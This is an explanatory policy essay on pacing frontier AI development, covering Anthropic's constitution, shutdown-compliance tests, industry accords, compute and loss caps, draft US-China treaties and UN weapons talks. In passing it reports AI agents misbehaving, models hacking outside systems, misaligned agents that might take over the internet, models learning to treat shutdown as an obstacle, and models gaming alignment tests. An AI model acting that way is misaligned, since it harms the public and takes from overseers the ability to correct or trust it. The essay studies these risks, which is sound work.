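Anthropic already uses its constitution to train its Claude models. In the version published in January 2026, the company asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight. Claude may disagree openly and decline to help with something it finds wrong, but should not use deception, sabotage or escape to avoid shutdown or retraining.

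Anthropic wants this priority to hold even when Claude is confident in its own judgment. The constitution's approach is closer to Benavoli and colleagues' proposal to give shutdown strict priority than to the off-switch game, where the robot defers only because it is uncertain.

A written rule works only if the model follows it. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's Fable 5 obeyed almost every stop request that it could verify. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol did too, and the tests can't show how much Anthropic's constitution contributed to Fable 5's obedience.

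### Competition and safety commitments

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that competition can strengthen such commitments. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a safety practice and its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff, customers or good publicity. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

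This is selection among company policies. Recruits can reward a practice only if they can see it, just as people in Lo and Zhao's model have to be able to tell which systems deserve their help. Amodei's evidence is his own recollection, and he has an interest in the conclusion, since he argues that the strategy works best for a company that is ahead. He accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that commercial pressure can also drive a race to the bottom.

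Recent disclosures fit his account fairly well. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much of its research AI systems perform, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, posted on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text, although he acknowledged that this would help competitors. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thanked Pachocki and said OpenAI had now shared more than Anthropic. Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Anthropic published its own record.

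Competition has also limited what outsiders can learn. METR, an evaluation group, had unusually broad access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it.

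The record on speed is also mixed. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. Yet Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

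It is hard to say how much of this is due to competition. A company may loosen its rules on replication because it fears falling behind, or because it has concluded that replication matters less than other abilities. Competition seems to have done the most to encourage commitments to share information and admit evaluators, which place a relatively small burden on companies. There is less evidence that it has made companies willing to slow down for long.

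### Agreements that companies and governments have made

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

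Amodei, who signed the accord for Anthropic, called it only a start, according to Basu. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as a success in itself because the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations but doesn't specify what they would require. It also sets no common pace for AI development, so companies can keep every promise in it and still race each other.

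Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside staff with access similar to that of employees. Amodei had promised this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Their job is to check safety practices, report incidents and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments avoid misunderstandings, but it would not reveal a secret research programme. In Gan's model, a pause would hold only if inspectors could find such a programme.

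In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written before the accord, Dave Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry set its own rules. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse. But Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to go public, and Karpf thinks society should stop trusting Amodei with so much power. He argues that regulation can change which uses of a technology the market rewards, much as Bostrom proposed to change which traits are fit.

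### Proposals to pace development

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when developers in a given place may build AI systems above a specified level of ability. A country could do this alone or with others.

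Amodei supported the idea in his September essay for two reasons. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but noted that some kinds of agreement between companies would be legally difficult without government help. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf.

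In his November essay, Amodei proposed five elements for a US law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following these voluntarily. It also expects its published figures on research and computing power to change if companies coordinate on pacing, which suggests that a company will not go as far alone.

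A limit on speed requires a quantity that can be measured. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. A cap would then limit the share of computing power used to make AI more capable. In an illustration, this share falls from 64% to 19%, and the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The cap is easier for companies to accept because they can sell the computing power they no longer use for research.

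Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting. The cap also limits only the share of computing power used for research, so the amount can still grow as total computing power grows. If the total doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a company that cut its research share from 64% to 15% would return to its original amount of research computing in just over a year.

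The cap could also strengthen selection among existing systems. If companies used the capacity it freed to run more copies of current models for customers, people's choices about which to keep would affect more systems.

Pachocki proposes a limit based on how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A related measure, perplexity, is easier to interpret:

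perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower losses and perplexities. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would promise not to train a model below a given loss until its methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached a specified milestone.

In reply, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wants shared measures for pacing and thinks loss is an excellent research tool, but he argues that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code, solve problems and behave as a helpful assistant, so a company could stay above the permitted loss while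 its agents became much more capable.

Reinforcement learning is also where Palisade's spokesperson thought models might learn to treat a shutdown notice as an obstacle. Two companies could start with equally good text predictors, and one could train an agent that stops on request while the other trains one that doesn't. A limit on loss would slow both companies equally.

Limits based on computing power can also miss capable models. Kaplan says that better methods have contributed more than computing power to recent gains in ability, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. A rule that applied only to individual models above that threshold would not cover most of those Claude models, including some that were among the most capable of their time. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz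 quotes prefers perplexity to computing power alone for the same reason, although he isn't sure perplexity is the right measure for pacing.

Other critics think the discussion has moved ahead of the science. Cotra argues that there is not yet much for auditors to verify, since researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught their models to do well on those tests. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one has said clearly what pacing would mean or how it would be enforced. He still expects governments to try it, and fears that without better plans they will rush into a bad version.

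### Draft treaties and the case for a pause

Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks AI can be built safely and will bring great benefits, and he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. Leicht adds that a country might stop and then have to restart from a worse position. In Gan's model, computing power builds up during a pause and makes the race faster when it resumes.

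Lifland (2026) takes the opposite view in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believe that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown by the US alone would end too soon. They want the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

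Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research needs. Amodei suggests that even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If that is enough time, a country might be able to use its existing lead. If the research takes ten years, Bostrom's objection that a restrained state falls behind its rivals applies to almost any national policy. Lifland and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods. Slowing the US would therefore slow China too, although it would not stop China's own research.

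The group's proposed treaty, Plan A, is an arms-control agreement between the US and China. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) explains that its central mechanism would let each side see essentially all of the other's AI research. If one country disliked what the other was doing, the two would discuss it and might agree to ban it. Researchers could also run experiments on each other's systems. Such access would help with the hidden cheating that weakens agreements in both Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's. But it would expose the trade secrets that Anthropic protected when it removed evidence from METR's report.

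Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The MIRI draft would stop dangerous advances in AI but let people keep using safe current systems. A coalition led by the US and China would limit the computing power used in training, track AI chips and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence.

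The restriction on research matters because of the progress in methods that Kaplan describes. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years developers who stayed within a fixed limit could build systems that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track ideas, so the research restriction is the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

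Neither government has adopted either treaty. Both drafts would slow or stop the arrival of more capable agents, but they would do less about agents already in use.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Negotiations over weapons that choose and attack targets with little or no human control give some idea of how rivals bargain over limits on AI. Governments had discussed such weapons at the United Nations for 13 years. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Large arms producers, including the US, Russia and Israel, opposed such rules.

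The talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two more years developing rules, but governments did not decide whether those rules would be legally binding. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations on a treaty and that the 128 countries involved will continue talking until 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the result as more talks without a firm commitment. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called it disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

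More than three-quarters of the countries favoured binding rules, but states with large arms industries, which had the most to give up, blocked them. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the US had proposed only a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement as an alternative.

A treaty on autonomous weapons is an imperfect comparison for an AI treaty. A state that gives up autonomous weapons may lose a military advantage without gaining much protection, whereas a state that pauses AI development may also protect itself from a catastrophe. In the models of races between states, leaders who fear such a catastrophe enough prefer to pause if they expect their rival to do the same. A treaty to slow the leading developers would also need fewer countries at first, perhaps only the US and China. But the US opposed binding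 rules in Geneva, and at home it has so far relied mainly on promises from AI companies.
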